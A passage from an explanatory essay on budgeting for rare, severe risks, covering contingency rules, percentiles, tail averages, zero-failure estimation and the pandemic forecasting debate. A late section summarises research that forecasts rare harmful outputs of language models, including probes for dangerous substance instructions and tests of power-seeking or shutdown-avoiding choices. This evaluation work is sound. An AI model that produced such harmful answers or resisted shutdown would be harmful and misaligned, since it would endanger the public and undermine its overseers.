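The same guidance shows that a single range can replace a list of moderate risks. It simulates an $80 million project with ten separate risks, which have probabilities from 10% to 100% and most likely effects of at most $5.3 million each. Replacing all ten with one range, from 5% to 20% of the base cost with 10% as the most likely value, gives broadly the same distribution. Multiplying each risk's most likely effect by its probability and adding the results gives $8.3 million, also about 10% of the base cost. For a list like this, the two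 methods differ mainly in how much safety margin the planner adds.

### What the official rules require

NASA's *NPR 7120.5F* normally requires the agency to budget any project costing more than $250 million at a 70% joint confidence level when it commits to building it. This means the project has a 70% chance, as estimated by simulation, of finishing both within budget and on time. The funding provided can be lower, but normally not below the 50% level. A senior official can approve a lower level for either the budget or the funding, with a written justification. In July 2026, GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* still described *NPR 7120.5F* as NASA's main project policy, although a NASA list of directives gave it an expiry date of 3 August.

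The UK relies more on ranges than on a single percentile. The UK government's *Cost estimating guidance* calls for a range that narrows as the project develops. According to Soma's *P50 P80 P95 confidence levels explained*, an explanatory web page, the official target for an early business case is a range from 20% below the expected final cost to 50% above it, and for the final business case it is 10% either way. The page describes P80 as a benchmark that many departments use, not a written requirement.

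HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK's guide to appraising public spending, tells officials to include the cost of risks and raise their estimates to correct for optimism. The 2018 edition, which Designing Buildings Wiki's *Contingency provision* quotes, more specifically suggested a contingency equal to the probability-weighted cost of the risks plus an adjustment for optimism.

Australia requires a probabilistic cost estimate for any project that seeks federal funding and is expected to cost more than $25 million. The Commonwealth's guidance explains how to produce the full distribution of possible costs, so decision-makers can choose a budget that matches the risk they are willing to accept.

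### One unlikely loss of $40 million

Suppose a project has a 5% chance of losing $40 million (the running example, with millions of dollars instead of hours). Multiplying the probability by the loss adds $2 million to the budget, which is $2 million too much if nothing goes wrong and $38 million too little if the loss occurs.

Budgeting to a percentile works no better. The P80 of this risk alone is zero, and so is the P95. In a simulation of the whole project, the risk raises the P80 slightly, but the size of the disaster hardly affects the increase. Suppose the project's other costs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $10 million. The P80 is $108.4 million without the risk and $110.0 million with it, because five runs in every 100 end in disaster and the budget has to cover 80 of the other 95. If the disaster cost $400 million instead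 of $40 million, the P80 would still rise by only $1.6 million, whereas the probability-weighted amount would go from $2 million to $20 million.

In its guidance, the Commonwealth of Australia likewise objects to holding $20 million against a 20% chance of a $100 million loss, because "if the event occurs, $100 million will be needed". It accepts probability-weighted amounts only for large groups of independent small or medium risks.

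Even a list of moderate risks can cost far more than the weighted sum. *Project Risk Costs* (2022) compared the sum with simulations of thousands of random lists of risks and of lists from 271 real projects. It concludes that the actual cost could be up to three times as high, and proposes a formula for scaling up the sum. If the probabilities and average costs are right, the sum equals the mean exactly, but a budget at the mean leaves little protection against bad luck. For example, the P95 for AACE International's ten risks is $30,000, three times their mean of $10,000.

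Tripling the sum would do little to cover a single severe risk. It would raise the $2 million to $6 million, but the loss would be $40 million. The article also warns that the sum will be too low half of the time. That is roughly true when many risks combine into a symmetrical distribution, but a single 5% risk exceeds its weighted cost only one time in 20.

### Contingency and management reserve

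AACE International suggests that projects should perhaps use management reserve, rather than contingency, to fund a risk that has an extreme impact or is the only one on the list. Management reserve is money or time held above the project's own budget, often for unlikely and severe events. AACE International expects projects to spend their contingency, which usually excludes extraordinary events such as major strikes and natural disasters. In its view, weighting risks by probability works best when there are perhaps five or ten or more, none of them large enough to overwhelm the total.

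Commonwealth of Australia guidance recommends a separate fund, with an agreed trigger and controls on its release, for projects that must go ahead despite the risk of a very large cost increase. It describes such projects as rare and gives emergency flood works and preparations for an Olympic Games as examples. The guidance excludes earthquakes and terrorist attacks from the contingency, so the owner has to insure against them or accept the risk.

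If a simulation leaves out a possible disaster, the budget is less likely to be enough than its percentile implies. For example, if the simulation omits an independent disaster that has a 5% chance of happening and would break the budget, a P80 budget is enough only 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of the time. Anyone approving a budget based on its percentile therefore needs to know which events the simulation included.

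Holding the reserve above the project level lets several projects share it, as tasks can share a buffer. If 20 projects each carry an independent 5% chance of losing $40 million, a central reserve of $120 million is nearly always enough and costs only $6 million per project. The saving is smaller if the disasters share a cause. For example, a NASA radar satellite launched late because a rocket failure on a separate Indian mission led to an investigation that also affected the satellite's launcher.

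Central control also helps keep the money available for disasters. When NASA's IMAP probe launched three months ahead of its committed date, the project had $22.2 million of development reserves left. According to GAO, it moved the money to its operations phase, where a little over half covered cost increases managers had already identified and the rest went into the operations reserves. That may have been sensible, but it meant that no other project in trouble could use the money.

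NASA splits a project's reserves between two levels. The project manager controls the reserves included in the project's agreement with the agency, and headquarters may hold the difference between that agreement and the agency's public commitment. These reserves may not cover a severe, unlikely loss, because a budget with a 70% chance of success can leave out the worst 30% of outcomes. If development costs seem likely to exceed the commitment by 15% or more, NASA must report to Congress. If they exceed it by more than 30%, Congress must reauthorize the project before work can continue beyond a set period.

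Unclear responsibility can make a disaster more expensive. The Office for Value for Money's *Value for money study* (2025) reports that the UK's largest projects had contingency that was neither fully funded nor properly assessed against the risks. It was also unclear who was responsible for each risk, which caused long delays while officials argued over who should pay. Such delays were costly because the high-speed railway HS2 was spending £20 million a day.

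The funding model for the Sizewell C nuclear power station was designed to settle in advance who would pay for a disaster. Shareholders had to commit money up to a limit that represented the upper probable cost, and a government support package applied beyond it. This arrangement doesn't reduce the cost of a disaster.

### Four projects with the same P70

Christian Smart, a cost analyst at the US Missile Defense Agency, argued that percentile budgets manage risk poorly even without a separate disaster. His *Here, There Be Dragons* (2012) compares four projects that would all receive $600 under a P70 rule.

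| Shape of the cost distribution | P70 | P80 | P90 | P95 | P99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | $600 | $680 | $770 | $840 | $930 |
| Normal | $600 | $660 | $744 | $814 | $944 |
| Lognormal | $600 | $763 | $1,064 | $1,401 | $2,347 |
| Pareto | $600 | $1,424 | $5,875 | $23,677 | $593,341 |

The triangular distribution has a fixed maximum, while the Pareto has an extremely fat tail. At P95 the Pareto project costs 29 times as much as the normal one, although the rule treats them alike. Smart concedes that a real government project would probably be cancelled long before its cost grew a thousandfold. The lognormal project is more realistic, but its P95 cost is still more than twice its budget.

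A percentile rule can give more money to the project with the milder tail. If one project's costs are normally distributed and another's are lognormal, both with a mean of $600 and a standard deviation of $200, the 70th percentile (P70) is $705 for the normal and $675 for the lognormal. The lognormal has worse extreme outcomes, but they lie beyond the 70th percentile.

Smart's other main objection is that when an agency with many projects funds each at its P70 or P80, the agency can be less likely to stay within its total budget than each project is to stay within its own. Officials had hoped the agency's chance would be much higher, perhaps above 90%. In Smart's example, two independent projects each cost $100, with a 25% chance of a $20 overrun. The P70 of each is $100, so the agency sets aside $200. But the chance that neither overruns is only 56.25%, so the P70 of their joint cost is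 $220.

This happens because $100 is below each project's mean of $105. The size of the gap depends on the shape of the distributions. Smart also simulated two lognormal projects, and the median of their total was 56.46, only slightly more than the 56.23 he got by adding their medians. The gap is much larger for rare failures like the one in the running example.

### Averaging the worst cases

Smart's remedy is the conditional tail expectation, which is the average outcome among the worst given share of cases. In the running example, the worst 10% of tasks consists of the 5% that fail and another 5% that take the usual 2 hours, so the measure is

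(0.05 × 42 + 0.05 × 2) / 0.10 = 22 hours

Smart defines the measure as the average of all outcomes above a percentile. When costs vary smoothly, averaging the outcomes above the P90 gives the same answer as averaging the worst 10%. Here it gives 42 hours, the only outcome above the P90 of 2 hours. Averaging exactly the worst 10% gives 22 hours at a 5% failure rate and 26 hours at 6%, whereas the P95 jumps between those rates. If the failure adds 80 hours instead of 40, the 22-hour result rises to 42 hours.

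In Smart's example of two projects, the average of the worst 30% of outcomes is $116.67 for each project, or $233.33 in total. The same average for their combined cost is $224.17, so an agency that reserves $116.67 for each project has more than the rule requires for both together. This average is called the conditional tail expectation, and for the combined cost it is never higher than the sum of the separate figures. That is one of four conditions for what risk theorists call a coherent risk measure. The other three are that a project that always costs more gets a higher figure, that changing the currency only rescales the figure, and that adding a fixed cost raises it by exactly that cost. Percentiles meet these three conditions but can fail the first.

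Insurers already set reserves using the conditional tail expectation, which is the average cost in cases beyond a chosen percentile. Smart cites Canadian actuarial standards, the Swiss solvency test and a recommendation from the US association of insurance regulators. He suggests that a project agency could keep a percentile as the trigger for extra funding and use the conditional tail expectation to decide how much to have ready. For a project with a mean cost of $100 million and a standard deviation of $50 million, the 70th percentile is about $115 million. If the cost passes that point, the project will need about $160 million on average, so the agency should be prepared to find another $45 million.

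This can still be the wrong amount for a single severe risk. The table shows the reserves that different rules give for the 5% chance of a $40 million loss.

| Rule | Money set aside | Unused if nothing happens | Missing if the loss occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| P80 or P95 of this risk alone | $0 | $0 | $40 million |
| Probability times cost | $2 million | $2 million | $38 million |
| Average of the worst 10% | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
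| Average of the worst 5% | $40 million | $40 million | $0 |

Averaging the worst 10% of outcomes gives a reserve that covers half of the loss only because the loss occurs in half of those outcomes. Averaging the worst 20% would give a reserve of $10 million. The choice of share is as arbitrary as the choice between P70 and P80, and it can matter more.

Soma objects to P95 budgets because they tie up money that could pay for other programmes, and the same objection applies to reserves based on the conditional tail expectation. In Smart's example of a lognormal project with a mean of $600 and a standard deviation of $200, the conditional tail expectation is about 25% above the budget at P70 and 21% above it at P80. Smart replies that an agency could set a lower trigger, such as the 60th percentile, so the policy need not cost much more overall. Sharing the reserve across projects reduces the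 total needed far more. If 20 independent projects each carry the $40 million risk, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is about $118 million for the group, compared with $400 million if each project reserves its own $20 million. On average, the group would still use only about $39 million of its reserve.

A planner also needs to know much more to calculate the conditional tail expectation than to find a P80. Like the mean, it depends on the chance and size of an event that the planner may hardly have seen. Smart says it should usually need fewer simulation runs than a percentile for the same accuracy. But in his own illustration, with only ten runs of a normal distribution, it had the larger error. The estimate was $756 instead of $832, an error of 9%, while the P70 was $687 instead of $705, an error of less than 3%.

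More runs would fix that error, but not a wrong guess about the tail. The Pareto distribution in Smart's table has an infinite mean, so the average of its worst cases is also infinite and can't be used to set a budget. An agency facing such a risk would have to limit its loss in some other way, for example by deciding in advance when to cancel the project.

### How far past projects overran

Planners can use records of past projects to estimate the size of the tail. Smart collected the cost growth of 112 NASA missions and found a median of 32.1% and a mean of 53.0%. Fourteen missions cost less than first estimated, by at most 25%, while the costs of 17 others more than doubled. The Hubble Space Telescope had the largest growth, at 385%. If the missions had been of similar size, an agency that raised every estimate by the median growth would still have been short by about 21% of the total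 original estimate.

These records contain few extreme cases. The worst 10% of the 112 missions is about 11, and Hubble alone contributes 35 percentage points to their average growth.

Smart concludes that costs vary so widely that missions exceeding a P70 budget will need another 89% on average. Since 30% of missions exceed it, he expects average growth of about 27% even under the P70 rule. These estimates are probably too high, because he assumes a lognormal distribution whose standard deviation equals its mean, while a lognormal curve that matches the mean and median of his data has a standard deviation of just under 60% of the mean. For a spread of 60%, his own table gives extra funding of 49% instead of 89%, which is still a lot of money to find in the middle of a project.

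*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, found that the typical estimate for the IT projects it studied was accurate and that the problem was almost entirely due to rare, very large overruns. NASA's typical estimate, however, was about a quarter below the final cost, so most missions would have been short of money even with a perfect allowance for disasters.

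A few projects can account for most of an agency's overruns. GAO reviewed 18 NASA projects in development in 2026, 16 of which had an earlier estimate. The median change in the estimated cost of those 16 over the year was zero, while the mean was an increase of about $30 million. Two projects, the Orion crew capsule and an upgrade to the rocket that carries it, accounted for about 98% of the year's $501 million in overruns. Orion also accounted for almost three quarters of the whole group's $4.7 billion in accumulated overruns. The median may be too low, because NASA was still reviewing the costs of several projects after changing its plans for the Moon.

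For the largest projects, an overrun may be the typical case. The Office for Value for Money reports that every UK mega project since 1980 has gone over budget. It defines a mega project as one with an estimated whole-life cost of more than £10 billion. The table shows the four completed projects it lists. Their costs are in cash terms, so inflation explains part of the growth.

| Project | Original estimate | Final cost | Ratio |
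|---|---|---|---|
| Crossrail | £14.8 billion | £18.9 billion | 1.3 |
| Channel Tunnel | £4.8 billion | £9.5 billion | 2.0 |
| London Olympics | £4 billion | £9.3 billion | 2.3 |
| Vanguard submarines | £5 billion | £12.5 billion | 2.5 |

Four projects are too few to show the shape of a distribution, but the cost of three of them roughly doubled or worse. A reserve for unlikely disasters is the wrong remedy when the original estimate is this far below the usual outcome. The London Olympics cost far more than the 2005 estimate, but the government set a more realistic budget in 2007, and the organizers delivered the Games on time and within that budget.

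## How can a failure that has hardly been seen be estimated?

Most planners have a much shorter record of their own work than a space agency with a hundred past missions, and that shorter record may not include any failures. Suppose a planner in the running example doesn't know the failure rate and averages the last 20 tasks. If the true rate is 5%, 36% of such records contain no failure, so the average is 2 hours. Another 38% contain exactly one, which gives the right answer of 4 hours. The other 26% contain two or more, and the average is 6 hours or higher.

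A longer record improves the estimate slowly. The planner needs 59 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 1,800 for a 95% chance that the average falls within 10% of the true mean. Even a long calm record can mislead. *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* (Makridakis and Taleb, 2009) gives the example of the Argentine currency, which stayed frozen for a decade in the 1990s and then made one large jump.

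### What a clean record rules out

A record with no failures does show that the failure rate can't be very high. If each task fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The planner can look for the highest failure rate at which a clean record would still turn up 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 tasks, p is 13.9%, so the mean could be as high as 2 + 40 × 0.139 ≈ 7.6 hours, almost four times the recorded average.

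For longer records, the limit on p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The rule gives a slightly high 15% for 20 tasks but works well for more than about 30. After 60 clean tasks the limit is about 5%, and after 300 it is 1%, so the mean could still be 2.4 hours.

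*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any of them had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper limit on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. The article calls it "premature or even irresponsible" to declare an operation the method of choice based on one such series.

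But the limit is a poor estimate of what will probably happen. Quigley, Revie and Dawson's *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes a hospital where about 2 in 500 feeding tubes had led to a serious complication, a rate of 0.4%. The hospital changed its procedure and then inserted 125 tubes without a serious complication. By the rule of three, the new risk could be as high as 2.4%, so the new procedure could look worse than the old one. The hospital would need 750 insertions without a serious complication to bring the limit down to the old rate.

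Quigley and colleagues propose 2/(5n) as a best estimate when there have been no failures, which gives 0.32% for the tubes. They interpret this as a reduction in risk, but the evidence for a reduction is very weak. If the risk had stayed at 0.4%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no failures in 125 tubes.

Drug companies face the same difficulty with side effects that appear only after a medicine goes on sale. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators' guidance is to estimate how common such an effect is by applying the rule of three to the number of patients studied. This can make a side effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

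### Borrowing a base rate from similar tasks

A planner with 20 clean tasks usually knows something about other tasks of the same kind. Bayesian statistics offers a simple way to combine the two. The planner treats the base rate, which is the failure rate among similar tasks, as if it came from an additional record with a chosen number of tasks. Suppose similar tasks fail 5% of the time, and the planner thinks this knowledge is worth 40 tasks of direct experience. That corresponds to 2 failures in 40 tasks. After 20 clean tasks, the estimated failure rate is

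(2 + 0) / (40 + 20) = 3.3%

and the mean is 2 + 40 × 0.033 ≈ 3.3 hours. If the next task fails, the estimate rises to 3/61, or 4.9%. Without the base rate, it would have jumped from zero to 4.8% because of one task.

| Method | Failure rate after 20 clean tasks | Mean duration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of failures in the record | 0% | 2.0 hours |
| Formula from Quigley and colleagues | 2.0% | 2.8 hours |
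| Base rate of 5%, worth 40 tasks | 3.3% | 3.3 hours |
| Every failure rate equally likely beforehand | 4.5% | 3.8 hours |
| Upper limit at 95% confidence | 13.9% | 7.6 hours |

Treating every failure rate as equally likely is less neutral than it sounds, because it means the planner thought, before seeing any tasks, that a 90% failure rate was as likely as a 1% rate. Hardly anyone believes that about a routine job, though here the assumption happens to give an estimate close to the truth.

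The difficult part is deciding how many observed tasks the base rate should count as. It should get a large weight if similar tasks all fail at about the same rate, and a smaller one if some kinds fail far more often than others. In the running example, the choice matters only moderately. Raising the weight from 20 tasks to 100 raises the estimated failure rate from 2.5% to 4.2%.

The choice of prior can matter much more for rarer events. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new X-ray dye that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The old dye caused them in 0.15% of patients. Before seeing the data, a doctor might expect the same risk from the new dye and be 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. Winkler et al. fit a prior to these two judgments that carries only as much weight as data from 28 patients, and after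 the 167 patients without a reaction, the estimated risk falls to 0.022%. A second prior from the same family fits the judgments equally well but carries as much weight as data from about 150 patients, and it gives an estimate of about 0.07%. Both estimates are far below the rule of three's 1.8%, but the second is about three times the first.

Winkler and colleagues also show that a deliberately high estimate isn't always the cautious one. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. To work out how likely she was to be ill, her parents needed the rate of false alarms. The rule of three's upper limit overstated that rate and so understated the chance that she had the disorder, putting it at under 2%. The best estimate of the rate, which also drew on what experts knew about the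 test, put the chance at 5.3%.

A planner should estimate the expected duration from the average of all the plausible failure rates. The mean duration rises in proportion to the failure rate, so using the upper limit would give an estimate that is too long. The planner should use the same average when applying the critical ratio. With an average of 3.3%, the plan should cover the whole failure if an hour short is more than 29 times as bad as an hour wasted. The upper limit is more useful for checking whether the plan could survive a higher failure rate than expected.

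### Asking an expert

When there is no base rate either, the planner may have to ask someone who knows the work. A common way to turn that person's judgment into a mean is the three-point formula from PERT, which the US Navy developed in the late 1950s to schedule its Polaris missile programme. The formula always gives the worst case a sixth of the weight, so its answer of 8.7 hours for the running example would be right only if one task in six failed.

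The formula also depends on numbers that people are bad at estimating. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a 1997 study by Connolly and Dean in which students estimated two times for each programming task, one they were 99% sure not to exceed and one they thought they had only a 1% chance of beating. The actual time should have fallen between the two in 98% of cases but did in only 57%. PERT originally used even more extreme values, the shortest and longest possible times, which Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say nobody can derive from experience.

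They offer a spreadsheet that uses less extreme values and relies on how past estimates turned out. Suppose someone estimates 30 minutes for a task, and half of similar past tasks took less than 130% of their estimates, while 90% took less than 200%. A lognormal curve through those two points has a mean of 41 minutes. This corrects sensibly for ordinary skew, but it would miss a rare failure. In the running example, at least 90% of tasks take exactly 2 hours, so a curve fitted to the same two percentiles has no spread and a mean of 2 hours.

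A planner will probably get a better estimate by asking separately how often the task fails and how long a failure takes. An expert who says 2% when the true rate is 5% is still wrong, but the planner can see where the number came from and check it against other people's records.

Expertise improves estimates of extremes but doesn't make them reliable. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021) asked 140 British experts and 2,086 other people in April 2020 to make four predictions about where the pandemic would stand at the end of that year, and to give ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure. The experts were more accurate and judged their own uncertainty better, but still substantially underestimated how far the pandemic would spread.

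### When failures have no typical size

So far, every failure has added 40 hours. If failures vary in length, the planner also has to estimate their average, and with a fat tail that can be harder than estimating how often they happen. Suppose a failure adds at least 40 hours, and the chance that it adds more than x hours is

P(X > x) = (40/x)^α

The tail exponent α measures how quickly failures become rarer as their length increases. Doubling the length divides the chance of a failure lasting that long by four if α is 2, but only by two if α is 1. When α is above 1, the mean length is 40α/(α − 1) hours, which is 80 hours for an α of 2 and 348 hours for an α of 1.13.

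At an α of 1 or less, the mean is infinite, even though every failure ends eventually. When α is exactly 1, half of all failures add between 40 and 80 hours, a quarter add between 80 and 160, an eighth add between 160 and 320, and so on without end. Each group is half as common as the one before, but its failures are twice as long, so every group adds the same amount to the mean, about 28 hours. The average of any sample is still finite, but it tends to grow as the record gets longer.

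An average can mislead even when the true mean is finite. With an α of 1.13, the longest 1% of failures account for 59% of all the time lost. A record of 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of these, and its average is then about 144 hours, compared with a true mean of 348. This is the clean-record problem again, but a planner who has seen 100 failures may feel well informed. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, calculate that an average from this distribution needs 10¹⁴ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They recommend treating any quantity with an exponent of 2.5 or less as impossible to forecast in practice.

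Many real tails have a limit, however, and some of these limits are physical. Makridakis and Taleb compared daily changes in the temperature in Paris and in the Dow Jones share index from 1900 to 2007. Both had more extreme days than would be expected under a normal curve. But the temperature never changed by more than about 11 degrees, roughly four standard deviations, while the largest move in share prices was more than 21 standard deviations. Makridakis and Taleb attribute the difference to physical laws, which constrain temperatures but not prices.

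Task durations have no such physical limit, but people can impose one by setting a deadline or cancelling the work. Suppose α is 1 and the planner abandons any failure once it has added 1,000 hours. The average failure then adds 169 hours, and the mean over all tasks is 10.4 hours. Raising the limit to 10,000 hours raises the mean only to 15.0 hours, so a planner who knows only roughly when someone would give up can still make a usable estimate.

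The limit matters more when the tail is fatter. If α is 0.5, the mean is 20 hours with the lower limit and 63 hours with the higher one, so the point at which someone will stop the work becomes one of the most important things to know. The limit has to be the point where work would actually stop, because organizations often continue long past the point where they said they would.

### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

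Statisticians argued publicly about how to handle such quantities in 2020, when the International Institute of Forecasters invited Nassim Taleb and the epidemiologist John Ioannidis to discuss COVID-19. The institute's *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020) describes both as critics of the forecasts. Ioannidis thought policymakers needed forecasts but considered the existing ones unreliable. Taleb objected to basing decisions on any single-number forecast.

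Taleb and colleagues start from an earlier study of 72 major pandemics, in which Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail exponent below 1 for the number of deaths. If that is right, past pandemics have no meaningful average, and a forecaster who correctly guesses a death toll has still not described the risk. The world's population limits the number of deaths, so the true mean is finite, but the limit is so high that a sample average is still useless.

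Taleb and colleagues conclude that governments should plan for the extremes, as the Dutch do when they build dykes for the highest floods rather than the average sea level. They also reject waiting for better data, because evidence about a rare disaster arrives after it has happened, and early measures such as quarantining travellers cost little compared with the disaster.

Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, agree that the forecasts were bad. One model predicted more than 23,000 deaths within a month of the state of Georgia reopening, but 896 people died. However, they call the criticism of single-number estimates a straw man, because serious modellers describe a skewed quantity with a full distribution. They also think the 72 pandemics are a badly biased sample. Historians recorded the most famous outbreaks, while thousands of others that each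 killed more than 1,000 people may have left no trace.

Taleb and colleagues reply that their method studies extremes on purpose, and that they get similar exponents from random selections of 30 of the 72 pandemics. The result therefore doesn't depend on a handful of cases, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a random selection from an incomplete record has the same gaps as the whole record. Similarly, if a company remembers only its most spectacular failures, its project planners will overestimate the length of its average failure.

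The two sides also disagree about the downsides of precaution. Ioannidis and colleagues supported an immediate lockdown while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, but compare a long one to fire insurance that costs more than the house. They point out that there is no single worst case to prepare for, only events with a chance of 0.1%, 0.001% or less, and that someone has to decide which are too unlikely to plan for. They want planners to also consider the extreme harms that precautions can cause. Taleb's position narrowed somewhat during the debate. Taleb (2020) first wrote that any source of uncertainty should lead to "the most paranoid route", but the joint paper says this holds "under some conditions" and limits it to risks that spread and threaten a whole system.

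Later evaluations give each side some support. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* found that the best models were quite accurate, but that 16 of 22 failed a test of whether they stated their uncertainty correctly, mostly because the modellers were overconfident. A full distribution is therefore better than a single number only if the distribution is wide enough. Both evaluations covered forecasts of an epidemic already under way, which are much easier to make than forecasts of the size of the next one.

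Taleb and colleagues also dismissed "superforecasting", a research programme that finds and trains people who are good at predicting political events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that the programme never tried to measure the tails of distributions. Its questions had roughly a 10% to 90% chance of a yes and would be settled soon. Tetlock and colleagues concede that the programme's methods may stop helping as events get rarer, and that nobody knows at what point.

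Their stronger argument is that precaution also depends on probabilities, even if nobody states them. A government can't afford to prepare for every imagined disaster, and it can't tell serious warnings from frivolous ones without judging how likely each disaster is. The same seems true of project planning, because a budget has to contain some number, and leaving out a rare failure in effect counts it as zero.

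### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that Cirillo and Taleb used, estimates the chance of very large events from the largest ones on record. In one common method, the analyst picks a high threshold, keeps only the cases above it, and fits a curve to the amounts y by which they exceed it:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

As *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) explains, the excesses approach this form under broad conditions as the threshold rises, so the analyst doesn't need to know the rest of the distribution. The scale σ measures how large the excesses are, and the shape ξ determines the kind of tail. If ξ is positive, the tail is fat, with α = 1/ξ. If ξ is negative, the tail has an upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ) and the tail thins out quickly.

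The shape makes little difference near the observed cases but an enormous difference far beyond them. Suppose failures exceed a threshold of 10 hours by 30 hours on average. The table compares two shapes with that average.

| Excess over the threshold | Chance if ξ = 0 | Chance if ξ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30 hours | 37% | 25% |
| More than 100 hours | 3.6% | 5.3% |
| More than 300 hours | 0.0045% | 0.83% |

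Ten failures are far too few to tell these shapes apart, yet the shapes give estimates of the 300-hour excess that differ by a factor of about 180.

The method also needs cases that come close to the failure. In the running example, every ordinary task takes exactly 2 hours. A curve fitted to those durations would never reach 42 hours, because the long tasks are caused by a separate event, not by a more extreme version of an ordinary day. Instead of duration, the planner would need to measure something that shows how close each task came to failing, such as how little disk space a computer had left during an update.

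A company may test a language model on a few thousand requests before releasing it to users who send billions. A harmful answer that never appeared in the tests may still appear after release. The same request can produce different answers each time, so *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability p that each request leads to a harmful answer. That probability might be one in a thousand for one request and one in a billion for another, even though both got a harmless answer in the test.

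One method converts each test request's probability of failure, p, into a score, −log(−log p). If the tail of the scores has the expected shape, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Fitting that line to the ten highest scores and extending it gives an estimate of the score that only one request in, say, 100,000 would exceed.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer.

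The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders of magnitude) for a lognormal curve fitted to all the test scores. The lognormal curve underestimated the true value 72% of the time, while the line through the top ten did so 34% of the time. Evidently, a curve that fits most of the data well can still predict the tail poorly.

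The forecasting errors also seem to have had a long tail. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts did better in a separate test of whether a model would choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Its forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the lognormal curve.

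Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many requests as they had tested, and drew both sets from the same source. Real users may ask for things that no tester thought of. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) builds on their method and notes that when a rare kind of request is missing from the test, the forecast will tend to be too low. It proposes training the model so that its worst cases follow the forecast more closely. A project planner can't usually redesign the work to make its failures easier to predict, but a company can sometimes choose a familiar technology over a new one because its failures are more predictable.

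Other recent work tries to make rare failures common enough to count. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) creates a deliberately unsafe version of a model, collects its harmful answers, and then gives each one a weight that reflects how likely the original model was to produce it. This is called importance sampling, and a simple version works for ordinary tasks. Suppose 8% of a company's computers are old, and a software update fails on half of those but on only 1% of the rest. A random sample of 20 computers would include one or two old ones. A technician who tests 20 old computers and 100 new ones will learn much more about the failures, and can then combine the two rates in their true proportions:

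0.08 × 50% + 0.92 × 1% ≈ 5%

The technician has to know beforehand that age matters. If the failures come from something nobody thought to vary, testing more old computers won't reveal it. Deliberately causing severe failures can also be dangerous, as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends one of these methods to 12 models that occasionally use extreme amounts of computing resources, a problem much like a task that runs far too long. It provokes the behaviour and estimates how often it would occur with ordinary requests. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses how to score such estimates, since one that is too low can hide a danger and one that is too high wastes effort on false alarms. Its scoring rule lets the user decide how much worse one error is than the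 other, as the critical ratio does for padding.

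## Should a planner who faces the risk only once use expected value?

Even a planner who knows the exact failure rate may doubt that an average applies to a task they will do only once. In the running example, they will spend either 2 hours or 42 on the task, not the average of 4.

### The long-run argument

A common defence of expected value is that it works best in the long run. Kosonen (2022) explains in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the average result of many trials is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected value of one trial. Someone who always picks the option with the best expected value will therefore almost certainly do best overall.

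Suppose a backup that takes 1 hour would prevent the 40-hour failure. The backup saves 2 hours on average, so it is worth making by expected value, but a planner who does the task once has a 95% chance of wasting the hour.

The usual reply is that a person or firm takes many different gambles. The planner may never do this task again, but will also have to decide whether to get a house surveyed, carry a spare part or check a contract. If 100 such decisions involve the same amounts of time and the same odds as the backup, and the risks are independent, the precautions take 100 hours and save 200 on average. There is an 88% chance that they save more time than they take.

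The gambles don't have to be similar, but the argument fails if one decision can outweigh all the others, just as one uncertain task can outweigh the rest of a long list. The planner also needs advice most for that kind of decision.

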